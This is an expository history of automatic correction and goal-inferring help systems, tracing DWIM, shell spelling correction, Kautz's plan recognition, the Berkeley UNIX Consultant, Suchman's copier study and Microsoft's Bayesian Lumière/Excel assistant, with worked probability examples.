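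Durchholz (2001), in *"Near Miss" error handling*, was harsher. He blamed DWIM's death on "overambition" and claimed that it never had quite enough information to choose the right correction, so the corrected code was usually worse than the original. However, he mistakenly believed that DWIM tried to correct every type of error, when it mainly handled undefined functions and variables without values. In the same message he praised simple spelling correctors in student compilers, which had rescued some of his own programs. Much of what DWIM did was similar to what these correctors did.

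### Spelling correction after DWIM

Programmers continued to build spelling correction into other systems. The shell, or command interpreter, in the eighth edition of Unix corrected directory names. If a user typed `cd /usr/blot` to move to a directory that didn't exist, the shell could move to `/usr/blit` instead and print its name. McIlroy (2020), in *V9 shell*, a message to a mailing list on Unix history, admitted that he had edited that edition's manual without knowing about the feature. He called silent correction "a terrible idea" and wrote that he had disliked DWIM from the start. A list member identified only as arnold (2020) replied in the same thread that this correction wasn't silent, because the shell printed the new directory, although the user did have to pay attention.

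When a shell corrects a `cd` command, the user can see the result and return with another `cd`, but the correction can do harm if the user relies on it first. McVoy (2020), also in the *V9 shell* thread, imagined someone moving to a directory to delete everything in it. If the shell chooses a different directory and the next command is `rm -rf ./*`, the user deletes the wrong files.

Bash, a later Unix shell, has the same kind of correction as an option called `cdspell`, as Ramey (2020) pointed out in the *V9 shell* thread. Ramey was willing to consider only one change, disabling it while the shell was running a list of commands. In a list, the next command runs before the user can read the printed correction and act on it.

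Another shell, tcsh, can ask before it runs a corrected command. In an example in its manual, under *Spelling correction*, the user types `lz /usr/bin` and the shell proposes `ls /usr/bin`, which lists the files in that directory. The user can accept by pressing Y or the space bar. According to another copy of *Spelling correction*, E returns the original line for editing, A abandons it, and any other key runs it as typed. DWIM usually went ahead if nobody answered, but tcsh needs the user's approval to make the correction. With such a prompt, the programmer in the Jargon File story could have rejected `delete *` and run his own command.

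The "did you mean" prompts in search engines also let a person accept a suggested spelling, or ignore it if the original was intentional. A search engine can safely make more speculative suggestions than a command interpreter, because showing someone the wrong search results doesn't delete anything.

Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect makes some changes without asking. It changes "teh" to "the" as the user types, which is almost always right because "teh" is not an English word. It can also change "(c)" to a copyright symbol when the user is labeling the third item in a list. As in the `delete *$` story, the original input was valid, but here the change appears right where the user is typing, and Undo reverses it. An occasional wrong guess therefore causes little trouble, though a writer who has to reverse the same correction repeatedly may reasonably turn it off.

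The range of possible corrections also matters. Cole (2020), in the *V9 shell* thread, quotes Bakul Shah's complaint that touch-screen devices "miscorrect using too large a vocabulary". DWIM's short lists mostly contained names that the programmer had been using, which excluded many plausible but wrong matches. People write messages about almost anything on a phone, so its corrections can't be limited to a few dozen recent words. A larger vocabulary includes more of the words people intend to write, but it also makes a mistyped word more likely to resemble one they didn't intend.

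Shah also remembered the PL/C compiler, one of the Cornell systems that repaired students' programs. PL/C reported its repairs in messages beginning "PL/C uses", and many students then wrote exactly what the messages specified, but their programs still didn't work. The repairs made the text legal but weren't necessarily what the student needed to write. Cole, who had taught introductory programming, wanted the compiler to produce a program that ran only after students had accepted a suggestion and repaired the code themselves.

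DWIM's messages and UNDO command depended on the user to recognize a bad correction. It was fair to expect this of the programmers who used Interlisp for research, but a beginner could have plenty of time to read the same message and still not know whether to accept the change.

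## Can a program read a goal from a user's actions alone?

PL/C could repair a student's program without knowing its purpose, but a helper would have needed to know it to find the remaining mistakes. Similarly, an operating system user may type only valid commands that together do the job slowly or do the wrong job. No error message appears, so a help system has to work out the user's goal from commands that succeeded.

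In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers studied this problem under the name plan recognition. A plan recognizer takes an incomplete record of someone's actions and tries to infer the plan behind them, which may let it predict the next step or suggest a better one. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, distinguishes two versions of the task, using terms he credits to Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen. In *keyhole recognition*, the observer watches as if through a keyhole and can't assume that the person is acting to inform anyone. In *intended recognition*, the observer can assume that the person is deliberately making their intentions clear.

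Most conversation relies on intended recognition, in which the speaker means the listener to recognize the speaker's goal. Someone who asks "Do you know how to delete a file?" expects to be told how. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, argued that users of question-answering systems expect responses to goals and plans they haven't stated, and proposed a design for systems that could provide them. Speakers make this easier by choosing words that the listener can connect with the request. A person copying a file doesn't choose the command to reveal a goal, and types the same one whether the copy is a backup, a new draft or a version for a colleague.

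### Matching commands to a plan library

Kautz and Allen published a theory of keyhole recognition in 1986, and Kautz later set it out in full. The designer first writes a *plan library*, a fixed stock of known goals and the steps that achieve them. Kautz's example for an operating system has two goals, renaming a file and modifying one, and two ways of renaming:

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Rename by moving | Move the file to its new name |
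| Rename by copying | Copy the file to its new name, then delete the original |
| Modify | Copy the file as a backup, edit the original, then delete the backup |

The library supports inferences from plans to actions, but a recognizer must infer plans from actions. Renaming a file by copying always involves a copy, but making a copy doesn't prove that the user is renaming a file. Kautz therefore assumed that the library is complete, so every action must belong to some plan in it. If the user copies a file, the recognizer can then conclude that the user is either renaming or modifying it, and it keeps both possibilities until later actions rule one out.

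To combine several actions, the recognizer looks for the smallest number of separate plans that could explain them all. If several explanations are equally small, it concludes only what they have in common. Suppose the user types these three commands, as in Kautz's example:

```
copy foo bar
copy jack sprat
delete foo
```

After the first command, the user may be renaming `foo` to `bar` or backing up `foo` before editing it. The second command leaves the same two possibilities for `jack`. Since no plan in the library contains two copying steps, the two commands must belong to different plans.

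Deleting `foo` shows what the user is doing with that file. If the deletion were part of the same plan as copying `jack`, the user would have deleted either `jack`, to finish renaming it, or the backup `sprat`. The recognizer therefore groups the deletion with the first command instead of assuming a third plan. A user who was modifying `foo` would have deleted the backup, `bar`, so only renaming fits. The recognizer concludes that the user has renamed `foo` to `bar` and is doing something still undetermined with `jack`. A help system could then point out that a single `move` command would have renamed the file.

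This was an advance on DWIM, because all three commands were legal and a spelling corrector would not have changed them. The recognizer also worked when a user started a second task before finishing the first, which Kautz noted is common at a terminal.

That flexibility requires the recognizer to consider whether each new action belongs to a plan already under way or starts another, and in the worst case the number of possible groupings grows exponentially. Kautz thought a practical system would need to assume more, for example that each action continues the most recent plan it fits. But that assumption is most likely to fail for people who jump between tasks.

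Knowing the situation can narrow the possible goals before the person has done much. In another of Kautz's examples, an observer watches a cook and knows there is no cream in the kitchen. If the cook makes noodles, the observer can rule out fettuccine Alfredo and predict that the cook will boil water. If the cook then makes marinara sauce, the observer concludes that the dish is spaghetti marinara. The lack of cream isn't part of any recipe, so someone has to supply that fact separately.

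### When the library is wrong, or the user is

Suppose a user copies `january` to `february` to use last month's report as a template, and then edits `february`. Kautz's small library has no plan for this. In the plan for modifying a file, the user edits the original and leaves the copy alone, so the two commands can't be part of the same plan. The recognizer would conclude that the user is modifying `february` and, separately, renaming or modifying `january`. It couldn't report that the user is doing something unfamiliar, because the theory assumes that the library contains every plan a user might have.

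A designer can add a plan for templates and another for sending a copy to a colleague. Each new plan covers more users but also gives the recognizer one more explanation for a simple copy. Kautz accepted this limit and intended the theory for "stereotypical behavior", in areas where a designer can list in advance every way to reach a goal. He suggested that understanding new plans might be better treated as a kind of learning.

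Mistakes cause a different problem. A user might back up `foo` as `bar`, edit `foo`, and then delete `foo` instead of the backup, losing the edited version. A colleague watching the screen might well notice the mistake, but the recognizer can explain the commands as two ordinary plans, one to rename `foo` to `bar` by copying and deleting, and a separate one to modify `foo`. Under that interpretation the deletion was intentional, so the program has no reason to warn the user.

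Kautz acknowledged that people often make planning errors and change their minds partway through. He proposed handling simple errors by adding a special plan called Error for each action, so that an action could count as a mistake. In the example of the deleted file, this adds the right explanation, a modification plus an error. But that explanation contains two plans, and so does a renaming plus a modification, so the rule of preferring the fewest plans doesn't distinguish between them.

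A user who changes their mind can also mislead the recognizer. If the user copies `foo` to `bar`, decides against it and deletes `bar`, the only plan that fits both commands is modifying `foo`. Kautz's theory allows for actions the observer hasn't seen, so it would imply that the user edited `foo` between the two commands, though no edit took place.

The preference for fewer plans can also favor an unlikely explanation. In Kautz's best-known example, the library contains hiking, hunting, cashing a check and robbing a bank. Someone gets a gun and goes to a bank. Robbery explains both actions with one plan, while the innocent explanation requires two, hunting and cashing a check. Unless it has information to the contrary, the recognizer concludes that the person is robbing the bank, even though bank robberies are rare and the evidence for one is weak.

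Kautz's theory lacks a prior, the term in Bayes' rule for how likely each plan is before any actions are observed. He thought a major strength of probabilistic methods was that they could represent some plans as more likely than others, and that his own theory could be extended to do the same. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991), Charniak and Goldman used a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain variables, to find the most probable plans. Lumière later relied on probabilities too.

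A program may correctly infer that a user is renaming a file and still miss the user's goal, because people seldom rename a file for its own sake and the library of plans can only include so many further purposes. Kautz conceded that it might be hard to say which activities need no further explanation, and that "stay alive" might be the only one. He let context determine how far an explanation should go.

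### The UNIX Consultant

A help system can avoid much of this guessing by waiting for a question. In the 1980s, Robert Wilensky's group at the University of California, Berkeley, built the UNIX Consultant, or UC, for newcomers to the UNIX operating system. Wilensky's progress report, *UNIX Consultant*, describes a system that would explain terminology, give the names and formats of commands, suggest plans, and help with commands that had gone wrong. Users typed their questions in ordinary English.

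A sample dialogue in Wilensky, Chin and colleagues (1988), *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project*, shows the goal inference most clearly. A user asks, "Is rn used to rename files?" The literal answer is no, since `rn` is a program for reading news. UC first translated the question into an internal representation. A component called PAGAN then produced hypotheses about the user's goal, which could be to learn how to rename a file or what `rn` does. Because "no" would have satisfied neither goal, UC explained what `rn` was for, named the command that renames files, `mv`, and gave an example of its use.

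This was closer to intended recognition than to keyhole recognition. The user had mentioned both `rn` and renaming, which left few plausible goals. With only the typed command `rn`, a recognizer would have had to determine whether the user wanted to read the news or wanted to rename a file and had guessed the command.

UC also estimated how much the user already knew. In two sample sessions, different users ask what the command `rwho` does. One has just asked how to delete a file, so UC classifies that user as a novice and lists the information `rwho` displays. The other has asked about an inode, a technical record UNIX keeps for each file. UC tells this user only that `rwho` is like `who`, except that it covers everyone on the network.

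One earlier question is weak evidence of expertise. A programmer new to UNIX could easily ask how to delete a file, and a beginner could have copied the word "inode" from instructions. If the program misjudged them, the programmer would lose a few seconds reading an unnecessary explanation, and the beginner might have to ask what `who` does, which is a small nuisance.

Wilensky's group did not want UC to adopt every goal its users had. When a user asked how to crash the system, UC's goal of helping conflicted with its goal of protecting the system. Protection took priority, so UC replied with an apology and a refusal. An administrator who asked the same question to learn what to avoid would presumably have received the same reply.

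Some answers depended on UC's knowledge base being complete, much as Kautz's inferences depended on the plan library. When asked what `ls -v` does, UC replied that `ls`, the command for listing files, had no such option. UC's knowledge base didn't include the option, and UC assumed that it listed every option of simple commands, so it treated the question as a misconception to correct. This works well as long as the knowledge base is updated when a newer version of a command adds an option.

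The sample dialogues also contain questions whose purpose UC couldn't have determined. When a user asked how to change the read permission of a file, UC gave the right command, but its example removed permission and the user might have wanted to grant it. Since UC couldn't run UNIX commands, the user could still notice the difference before typing the command.

Wilensky and colleagues described help as "fail-soft", meaning that a consultant can be useful even if it sometimes can't answer. They contrasted this with a program that people must go through to operate the computer, where a failure leaves them with little recourse. UC was a research prototype, and they did not think it had to become a usable product. The dialogues show that the design could work on questions of this kind, but not how often UC would have inferred the right goal from the questions of people who had never seen it.

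### Suchman and the copier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman posed the best-known challenge to plan recognition. She studied people using a photocopier at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where Teitelman had taken Interlisp. Suchman (2021) recalls in *Talk with Machines, Redux* that the work began as a doctoral dissertation, submitted at Berkeley in 1984. Xerox issued it as a report the following year, and it became the book *Plans and Situated Actions* in 1987.

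The copier was large and complicated, and written instructions were of limited help. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) imagines a copier covered in sets of instructions, each meant to clarify the one before. Xerox instead attached a computer-based "expert help system". In Duguid's account, the idea was that engineers could design the machine to understand users who couldn't understand it. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), the second edition of Suchman's book, describes the wider theory behind such systems, in which expertise consists of a body of propositions about a subject and rules for using them.

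The designers assumed that a user's purpose would provide enough context to interpret the user's actions. According to an online summary of *Plans and Situated Actions*, the system guessed the user's plan from whatever actions it could detect, then used that plan to interpret later actions. An early wrong guess could therefore affect how the system interpreted everything that followed.

Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time and examined the tapes with conversation analysis, a method of closely studying how people make sense of one another's words and actions. The copier could detect a pressed button or an opened cover, because these changed its own state, but it could not detect what people said, looked at or misunderstood. With the tapes, she could compare what the users were trying to do with the few actions the copier could detect.

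She studied both trouble that went unnoticed and false alarms. In an invented example of the first, two people want to copy an article from a bound journal but choose the procedure for loose sheets. Each button they press afterward is correct for loose sheets, so the copier displays the next instruction as usual. They take this as a sign that they are on the right track, and their button presses give the system no evidence of the mistake.

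Users can also think they have made a mistake when they haven't. Suppose the copier repeats an instruction because the users must carry out the same step for every page. People often repeat themselves when the listener has got something wrong, so the users may decide that their first attempt failed and try to correct it. A person giving the instruction would probably see their confusion and explain, but the copier detects only their next actions, which may look like the start of another task.

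Misunderstandings like these are also common between people. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) argues that successful communication depends less on reliably recognizing intentions than on noticing and repairing misunderstandings. Each person can look at the same situation, see how the other responds, and try again. The copier's users could do this with one another, but only to a very limited extent with the machine.

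Suchman called the copier's insensitivity to particular circumstances both a central resource for its designers and a fundamental limitation. It was a resource because anyone who did roughly what the designers expected could finish the job with the same sequence of instructions, and the copier needed no information about each person. The limitation appeared when someone departed from the expected sequence without causing a change that the copier could detect as an error.

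Her recordings show both sides of the exchange, so the study is strong evidence about how such breakdowns occur. It is weaker evidence about how common they would be elsewhere, because she chose one machine and people who had never used it. Experienced users would presumably have strayed less often. She said she aimed to examine the assumptions behind the design, not to criticize that particular copier.

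### Do plans determine what people do?

Suchman drew a much broader conclusion about human action. She opened with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two navigators. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets out with an objective and steers by the wind, waves, stars and any other cues he finds along the way. He can point toward his destination at any time but can't describe his course in advance. Suchman argued that all purposeful action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning goes into it.

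On this view, a plan made in advance has to be vague because nobody can foresee all the circumstances they will face, and a plan reconstructed afterward leaves out the improvising. She wrote that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". But in an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she said that plans are useful in all sorts of ways, though a person must actively apply them to the circumstances.

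If she was right, a bigger plan library would not have solved the copier's problem. Two people with the same plan may do different things when a page jams or an instruction puzzles them, and the library can't list every response. The recognizer would then compare their actions with steps their plan never specified.

Planning researchers had several answers. One was that planning doesn't require following a fixed list of steps. Even the European navigator in Suchman's example alters his plan when something unexpected happens. In a 1993 special issue of *Cognitive Science*, the psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that programs built on symbols and internal representations could respond to changing situations, and that the supposed alternatives also used symbols. Suchman later reused material from that issue in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*.

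This answer is a reasonable defense of planning in general, but a weaker defense of the copier. A program that revises its own plan already has a goal and can check whether a step succeeded. The copier had to recognize someone else's plan, which meant inferring the goal, the revision and the reason for the revision from only button presses and similar events.

Some plan recognition researchers had stated their assumptions more modestly than Suchman's target might suggest. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988), an abstract from Bell Labs, lists as one of the field's simplifying assumptions that everyone's planning knowledge is valid and complete. This assumption lets a designer use one plan library for all users. Kautz likewise restricted his theory to correct plans and an observer who knows them all. First-time users of a complicated copier don't fit these assumptions well.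 They need help because they don't yet know the correct plan.

Suchman's later explanation of the failure is also narrower than her claim about human action. In the same Women of IxD interview, she said the system could detect too little of people's activity to follow them just by assuming they were carrying out a plan. A planning researcher could accept that explanation and conclude that the system needed better sensors.

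## How did Lumière infer what an Excel user needed?

Kautz's theory could not represent one plan as more likely than another, and the copier that Suchman studied could detect little beyond button presses. Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research tackled both problems in Lumière. The project's main prototype, Lumière/Excel, was a help system for the spreadsheet program. It kept a running estimate of what the user probably needed, based on the menus they opened, their pauses, the commands they undid and, if they typed a question, its words. The group first showed it to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how it worked.

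### Experts behind the screen

The group first wanted to know whether people could infer what an Excel user needed. They ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which hidden people play the part of the automated system, with psychologists at Microsoft's usability laboratory.

Users with varying experience of Excel worked through a set of spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow their activity, occasionally guess how to help, and show its advice on a second monitor. In fact the advice came from experts in another room. The experts could see the user's screen, mouse movements and typing, but they could not hear the user and did not know what the tasks were. Users and experts both thought aloud while cameras recorded them. According to *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's web page about the research, the team used the tapes and transcripts to find the clues that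 the experts had relied on.

The experts could identify users' goals by watching, but they found it hard. They were typically uncertain about both what a user was trying to do and which advice would be worth giving. Sometimes an expert was confused for a while and then recognized the goal with an "Aha!".

Users read the messages carefully and often took them seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. When an expert guessed wrong, the user often got distracted and started trying the feature the message described. The expert took this as a sign that the guess had been right and sent more advice of the same kind, which drew the user further from the task.

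Bayes' rule shows why the expert should have given this sign little weight. Suppose that, without any advice, 60 percent of people who need help with charts soon open the chart menu, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but with them, seeing someone open the menu multiplies the odds that they need chart help by 12. After a message about charts appears, the figures might be 80 percent and 40 percent, because many people who don't need help open the menu to find out what the message meant. Opening the menu would then only double the odds.

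As the experts improved with practice, they offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps, and began messages with conditions such as "if you are trying to do x, then...". The condition let the user, who knew the goal, finish the inference and ignore the message if it didn't apply.

Horvitz and colleagues don't report how many users or experts took part, how often the experts identified the right goal, or how much time users lost to bad advice. They don't compare these users with others who worked without help. The study is good evidence that advice can mislead the adviser in this way, but not of how often it does. Horvitz and colleagues treated the experts' difficulties as a sign of how hard the task would be to automate. This is reasonable, though a program can count and time a user's actions more exactly than a person can, and knows far less about why someone might be making a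 spreadsheet.

### Goals, needs and competency

Horvitz and colleagues laid out the problem as an *influence diagram*, a Bayesian network that also includes the actions the program could take and the value of each outcome to the user. They distinguished a *goal*, the task at the focus of the user's attention, from a *need*, information or an automated action that would reduce the time or effort needed to reach the goal.

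Two people may both want to make a chart. One makes charts every day and needs nothing, while the other can't find the command. A plan recognizer that correctly identified the goal would have no reason to treat them differently, and its advice would annoy the first user. In the influence diagram, the two users' needs differ because their competency differs. The main links are these:

- The user's background and any help they have already received affect their competency.
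- Their goals and competency affect their needs.
- Their needs affect what they do with the mouse and keyboard, and which words they use if they ask for help.
- Their goals affect the state of the document, such as whether it contains a chart and whether the chart is visible or selected.

In the diagram as described, earlier help affects a user's actions only by changing what the user knows. The diagram has no separate link for someone who tries a feature just because a message mentioned it, although this behavior had misled the experts.

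The links run from causes to effects, but the program could observe only some of the effects and had to infer the causes from them. In one small network, a user who would welcome help is more likely to pause and to have just searched through several menus. A distraction also makes people pause, but it doesn't make them search menus. A pause that follows a menu search is therefore better evidence that the user would welcome help than a pause alone.

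Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, in *Intelligent user assistance facility*, a patent they applied for in 1996, give figures for a similar clue: the user selects a chart and then pauses. They put the probability of this at 15 percent for users who need help with charts and 0.5 percent for those who don't. In their example, the user's background and the state of the document have already put the probability of needing chart help at 4 percent. Among 1,000 such users, 40 need the help and 6 of them select a chart and pause. Of the other 960, about 4.8 do the same:

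P(needs chart help | selects a chart and pauses) = 6 / (6 + 4.8) ≈ 0.56

Most people who need chart help don't do this, but they are thirty times as likely to do it as everyone else, so it is still strong evidence of that need. The patent gives only 7 percent at this stage of the example, which doesn't follow from the likelihoods it lists. The figures help explain the method, but they are poor evidence of how the prototype behaved.

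### From clicks to evidence

None of this evidence required an error message. The experts in the Wizard of Oz study had relied on several kinds of behavior, and each could also have an innocent explanation:

| Kind of evidence | What the user does | Could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Opens several menus, scrolls through text, or clicks on areas that do nothing | Browsing to see what Excel offers |
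| Focus of attention | Selects an object, or stays on one part of the document after scrolling | Reading the figures |
| Introspection | Pauses suddenly after a period of activity, or slows down | Answering the telephone |
| Undesired effects | Undoes a command, or opens a dialog box and closes it without using it | Trying an option to see what it does |
| Inefficient commands | Takes several steps where a shortcut exists | Preferring a familiar method |
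| Document content | Works with content or structures that are typical of a particular task | Editing a file that someone else designed |

In their first systems, Horvitz and colleagues concentrated on the first five kinds. They deliberately did not model in detail the common-sense knowledge a person would use to understand a document's contents. Lumière/Excel could take into account that a spreadsheet contained a chart, but not what the chart was about.

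Suppose a user charts annual sales, and Excel plots the years as a second set of sales figures, producing a nearly flat line at around 1,990. The user selects the chart and pauses. Lumière could infer that the user probably needed help with charts, but that covers many possible problems. A colleague would recognize the numbers as years and know what to fix, whereas Lumière didn't interpret the spreadsheet's contents. Leaving this out made the prototype feasible, since a spreadsheet can be about anything from a school timetable to a company's debts, but it also meant that Lumière had to infer the problem mostly from signs of difficulty.

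Even those signs were hard to obtain, because Excel had not been designed to report what its users were doing. Horvitz and colleagues needed the Excel team to make special versions that supplied a stream of events, including some mouse and keyboard actions, the opening of menus and dialog boxes, and the selection of cells, rows, columns and charts. The stream did not contain everything the researchers wanted, so they had to adapt their definitions of evidence to what it did contain.

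A raw event such as "menu opened" reveals little by itself. The group therefore wrote the Lumière Events Language, in which a designer could combine raw events into more meaningful ones. Its main operators were as follows, with simple examples of what each could detect:

| Operator | What it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | How often an event occurs within a given period | Menus opened four times in ten seconds |
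| Oneof | At least one event from a set | Saving with either the toolbar or the keyboard |
| All | Every event in a set, in any order | Changing the font, the borders and the alignment |
| Seq | Events in a given order, possibly with others between them | Copying a cell and later pasting it |
| TightSeq | Events in a given order with nothing between them | A chart command followed immediately by Undo |
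| Dwell | No user action for a given time | Five seconds without typing or using the mouse |

The patent defines "Dwell on Chart" as the selection of a chart combined with a dwell of five seconds. A designer could use that event to build another. The group defined events such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering" in this way, but found it difficult because each had to be an exact pattern of clicks and intervals. This meant deciding, for example, how many seconds without activity counted as a pause.

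People work at different speeds, so a fixed time limit would have made slow workers look hesitant. The language could adjust its time limits to how quickly the user normally gave commands. If five seconds counted as a pause for an average user, the limit might be ten for someone half as fast. DWIM's fast-typist setting had a similar purpose, but Lumière could measure the user's speed itself.

### How old evidence faded

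People switch tasks, so a menu search from ten minutes ago is weak evidence about what someone wants now. The most thorough approach would be to model the user's goal at each moment as dependent on the goal a moment earlier. Horvitz and colleagues studied such models, but the extra variables and links made them much more complex. In the patent, they warn that these models could be too slow for someone using the program.

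Instead, they estimated only the user's present goal and gave each observation less weight as it aged. Their earliest networks defined events with a simple time cutoff, such as "user performed action *x* less than *y* seconds ago". With a limit of 30 seconds, a menu search would count fully after 29 seconds and not at all after 31.

A later version replaced the cutoff with a gradual decline. For each kind of evidence, experts estimated a *horizon*, the period during which it kept its full strength, and how quickly it faded after that. They could measure both in seconds or in user actions. When the decline was exponential, the group found it useful to ask experts for a "likelihood half-life", measured in actions since the event.

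Here is an invented example. Suppose that 10 percent of users need help with charts at a given moment, and that searching the chart menus is nine times as likely among them as among other users. Just after such a search, the probability of needing chart help is 50 percent. Let the half-life be four actions, with no initial horizon. Evidence that has completely faded should leave the probability where it began, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. The search begins with a ratio of 9, which is 8 above that level, and the excess halves every four actions:

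| Actions since the menu search | Likelihood ratio | Probability of needing chart help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 36% |
| 8 | 3 | 25% |
| 12 | 2 | 18% |
| Many | Close to 1 | Close to 10% |

Lumière's method differed slightly because it treated completely faded evidence as if the user had never searched the menus. If people who need chart help usually search the menus, not searching is mild evidence that the user doesn't need it, so the final probability would be a little under 10 percent.

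A half-life measured in actions preserves evidence while a user is away, whereas one measured in seconds does not. If someone searches the chart menus and then goes to lunch, a half-life in seconds will have erased the evidence by the time they return. Actions seem the better measure here, since the user will probably resume the same task.

Neither measure works well for a task that the user has set aside. Someone making a chart may notice an error in the data and take twenty actions to correct it before returning to the chart. Kautz's recognizer would have kept the unfinished plan as a possibility, but the growing number of combinations made it slow. Lumière avoided that problem, but its estimate for charts would have fallen until the user worked on the chart again.

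### Forty problems and 600 words

Lumière/Excel considered about 40 problems that covered a large part of Excel. This list had some of the same limits as a plan library. If a user's problem was not on the list, Lumière/Excel still divided the probability among the problems that were. In one version described in the patent, a user who asked for help saw no suggestions unless the five most likely topics had a combined probability of at least 40 percent. This threshold would have suppressed some poor guesses, but not those in which misleading evidence pointed strongly to one topic.

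The user could also type a question, and the prototype recognized about 600 terms. Heckerman and Horvitz (1998), in *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries*, explain that people had trouble finding help because they didn't know Excel's vocabulary. Someone might ask about a "graph", but Excel's index of help topics contained only the word "chart". A list of synonyms could have fixed that case, but it would not have handled words that fit several problems to different degrees, so Heckerman and Horvitz used probabilities here too.

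For each problem, usability specialists estimated how likely a person with that problem would be to use each relevant word. The program then applied Bayes' rule:

P(problem | query) ∝ P(problem) × P(each recognized word in the query | problem) × (1 − P(each recognized word missing from the query | problem))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program multiplied together one factor for every word in its vocabulary. If the specialists had not linked a word to a problem, the program used a small default probability. Without it, a single unexpected word would have reduced the product to zero and ruled out the right answer.

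To make the calculation manageable, Heckerman and Horvitz assumed that the user had only one problem at a time, that word order didn't matter, and that each word was independent of the others once the problem was known. The basic method therefore couldn't distinguish "copy the chart to the table" from "copy the table to the chart". They accepted that these assumptions lost information and added some of it back during testing. For example, "a chart" often refers to one the user wants to create, while "this chart" refers to one that exists. Using this distinction, the program assigned lower probabilities to topics about creating things when the user wanted to modify something.

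When the user typed a query, Lumière/Excel combined its estimates from words and actions by multiplying them, with a weight that could favor one source. Suppose that a user has been adjusting columns and asks, "How do I add a title?" In this invented example, the two sources have equal weight:

| Problem | From actions | From words | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column widths | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 24% |
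| Charts | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 60% |
| Printing | 10% | 40% | 0.04 | 16% |

The program divides each product by their total, 0.25, so that the results add up to 100 percent. Charts rank first because both sources give them reasonable support. Each estimate may already include a problem's prior probability, so this method can count it twice, which would favor common problems. Designers could adjust the weight to improve the results, but that wouldn't remove the error.

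In a more natural example from the patent, a user who has been formatting text and changing the appearance of rows and columns asks, "How do I make this look prettier?" The question doesn't name any feature of Excel, and "this" could refer to anything on the screen. The program combined the question with the user's recent actions and recommended automatic formatting first, along with help on alignment, borders and fonts.

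Heckerman and Horvitz report that the query system performed significantly better than keyword-based help, but they call the test of the prototype informal and give no figures for it. They give figures for a much larger commercial version, which covered thousands of topics. Developers required it to include a good answer among its first five suggestions for at least 99 percent of prepared test queries. In studies with users, who could rephrase a question up to three times, the first five suggestions included a good answer for about 75 percent of queries. Many of the failures came from people who typed a single vague word. These results concern typed questions, where the user is trying to communicate a need, so they don't measure how well Lumière inferred needs from actions alone.

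### The competency profile

Berkeley's UNIX Consultant could classify someone as a novice from one earlier question. Lumière/Excel kept a *competency profile*, a stored record of what the user had shown they could do in Excel. Users could also state their own level of experience.

The profile recorded which help topics the user had read and whether they had completed certain tasks that indicated skill. Lumière/Excel saved it in the Windows registry, where the operating system keeps its settings, so it was still available the next time the user opened Excel. Experts could add a separate competency variable for each area of the program, since a user might know formulas well but not charts.

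In the patent's formatting example, the program first used an expert user's profile and recommended help with fonts, advanced formatting and the dimensions of the spreadsheet. With a novice's profile and the same recorded actions, it recommended help with basic work on rows and columns, changing alignment, and basic chart formatting. The program combined the same evidence with different expectations about what each type of user would find difficult.

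However, successful use is only indirect evidence of knowledge. A user might complete a task by following a colleague's instructions without learning how to repeat it, and a help topic that stays on the screen for two minutes may not have been read. The profile was probably more reliable than UC's single question because it could accumulate evidence over many sessions, but Horvitz and colleagues don't report how accurate it was.

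Lumière/Excel also used its estimates to recommend reading at the end of a session. It counted how often the probability of each need had passed a set level, left out topics the user had already reviewed, and suggested the rest for later study. A wrong suggestion at that point would waste a little reading time without interrupting work.

### Offering help without a request

The prototype calculated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment separately from the probabilities of the different needs. If the first probability passed an intervention threshold, a small window appeared with the program's suggestions. This was *proactive help*, which a system offers without being asked.

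In one demonstration, the user searched through several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused. In a similar sequence in the patent, selecting the whole sheet and pausing raised the estimated probability that the user wanted help from 26 to 89 percent. The program then suggested help with formatting cells, checking spelling and performing calculations. People do all three of these very different tasks on whole spreadsheets, so the program could assign a high probability to the user wanting help without identifying which task they needed help with.

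Horvitz and colleagues tried to make a wrong offer of help easy to ignore. According to Horvitz, the help window did not take over the keyboard, so the user could keep typing in the spreadsheet. If the user didn't move the mouse over the window or interact with it, the words "Sorry for the Bother..." appeared in its title and it closed. The program would not offer help again until its list of most likely topics had changed.

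DWIM, by contrast, usually treated silence as consent. Lumière had much less reason to do so, because an Excel user who ignored an offer of help could carry on working. But a user who wanted help might miss the offer while looking at another part of the screen.

The window also contained a slider that changed the threshold when the user moved it toward "bother me less" or "bother me more". A user who hated interruptions could raise the threshold and see only offers for which the estimated probability was very high. Horvitz and colleagues also experimented with setting the threshold by analyzing benefits and drawbacks.

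If a user set the threshold at 80 percent, at least four out of five offers would be welcome only if the program's probabilities matched how often users really wanted help. Those probabilities depended on experts' estimates. Even if the estimates were too high or too low, the slider could still be useful as long as higher probabilities generally went with a greater need for help. A user could move it until the interruptions became tolerable, without knowing what the number meant.

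The slider required users to know their preferences and take the trouble to express them. *Who's Asking For Help?*, a later paper by Hui and Boutilier, treated both a user's needs and their preferences for interaction as uncertain, and modeled the user with a Bayesian network that changes over time.

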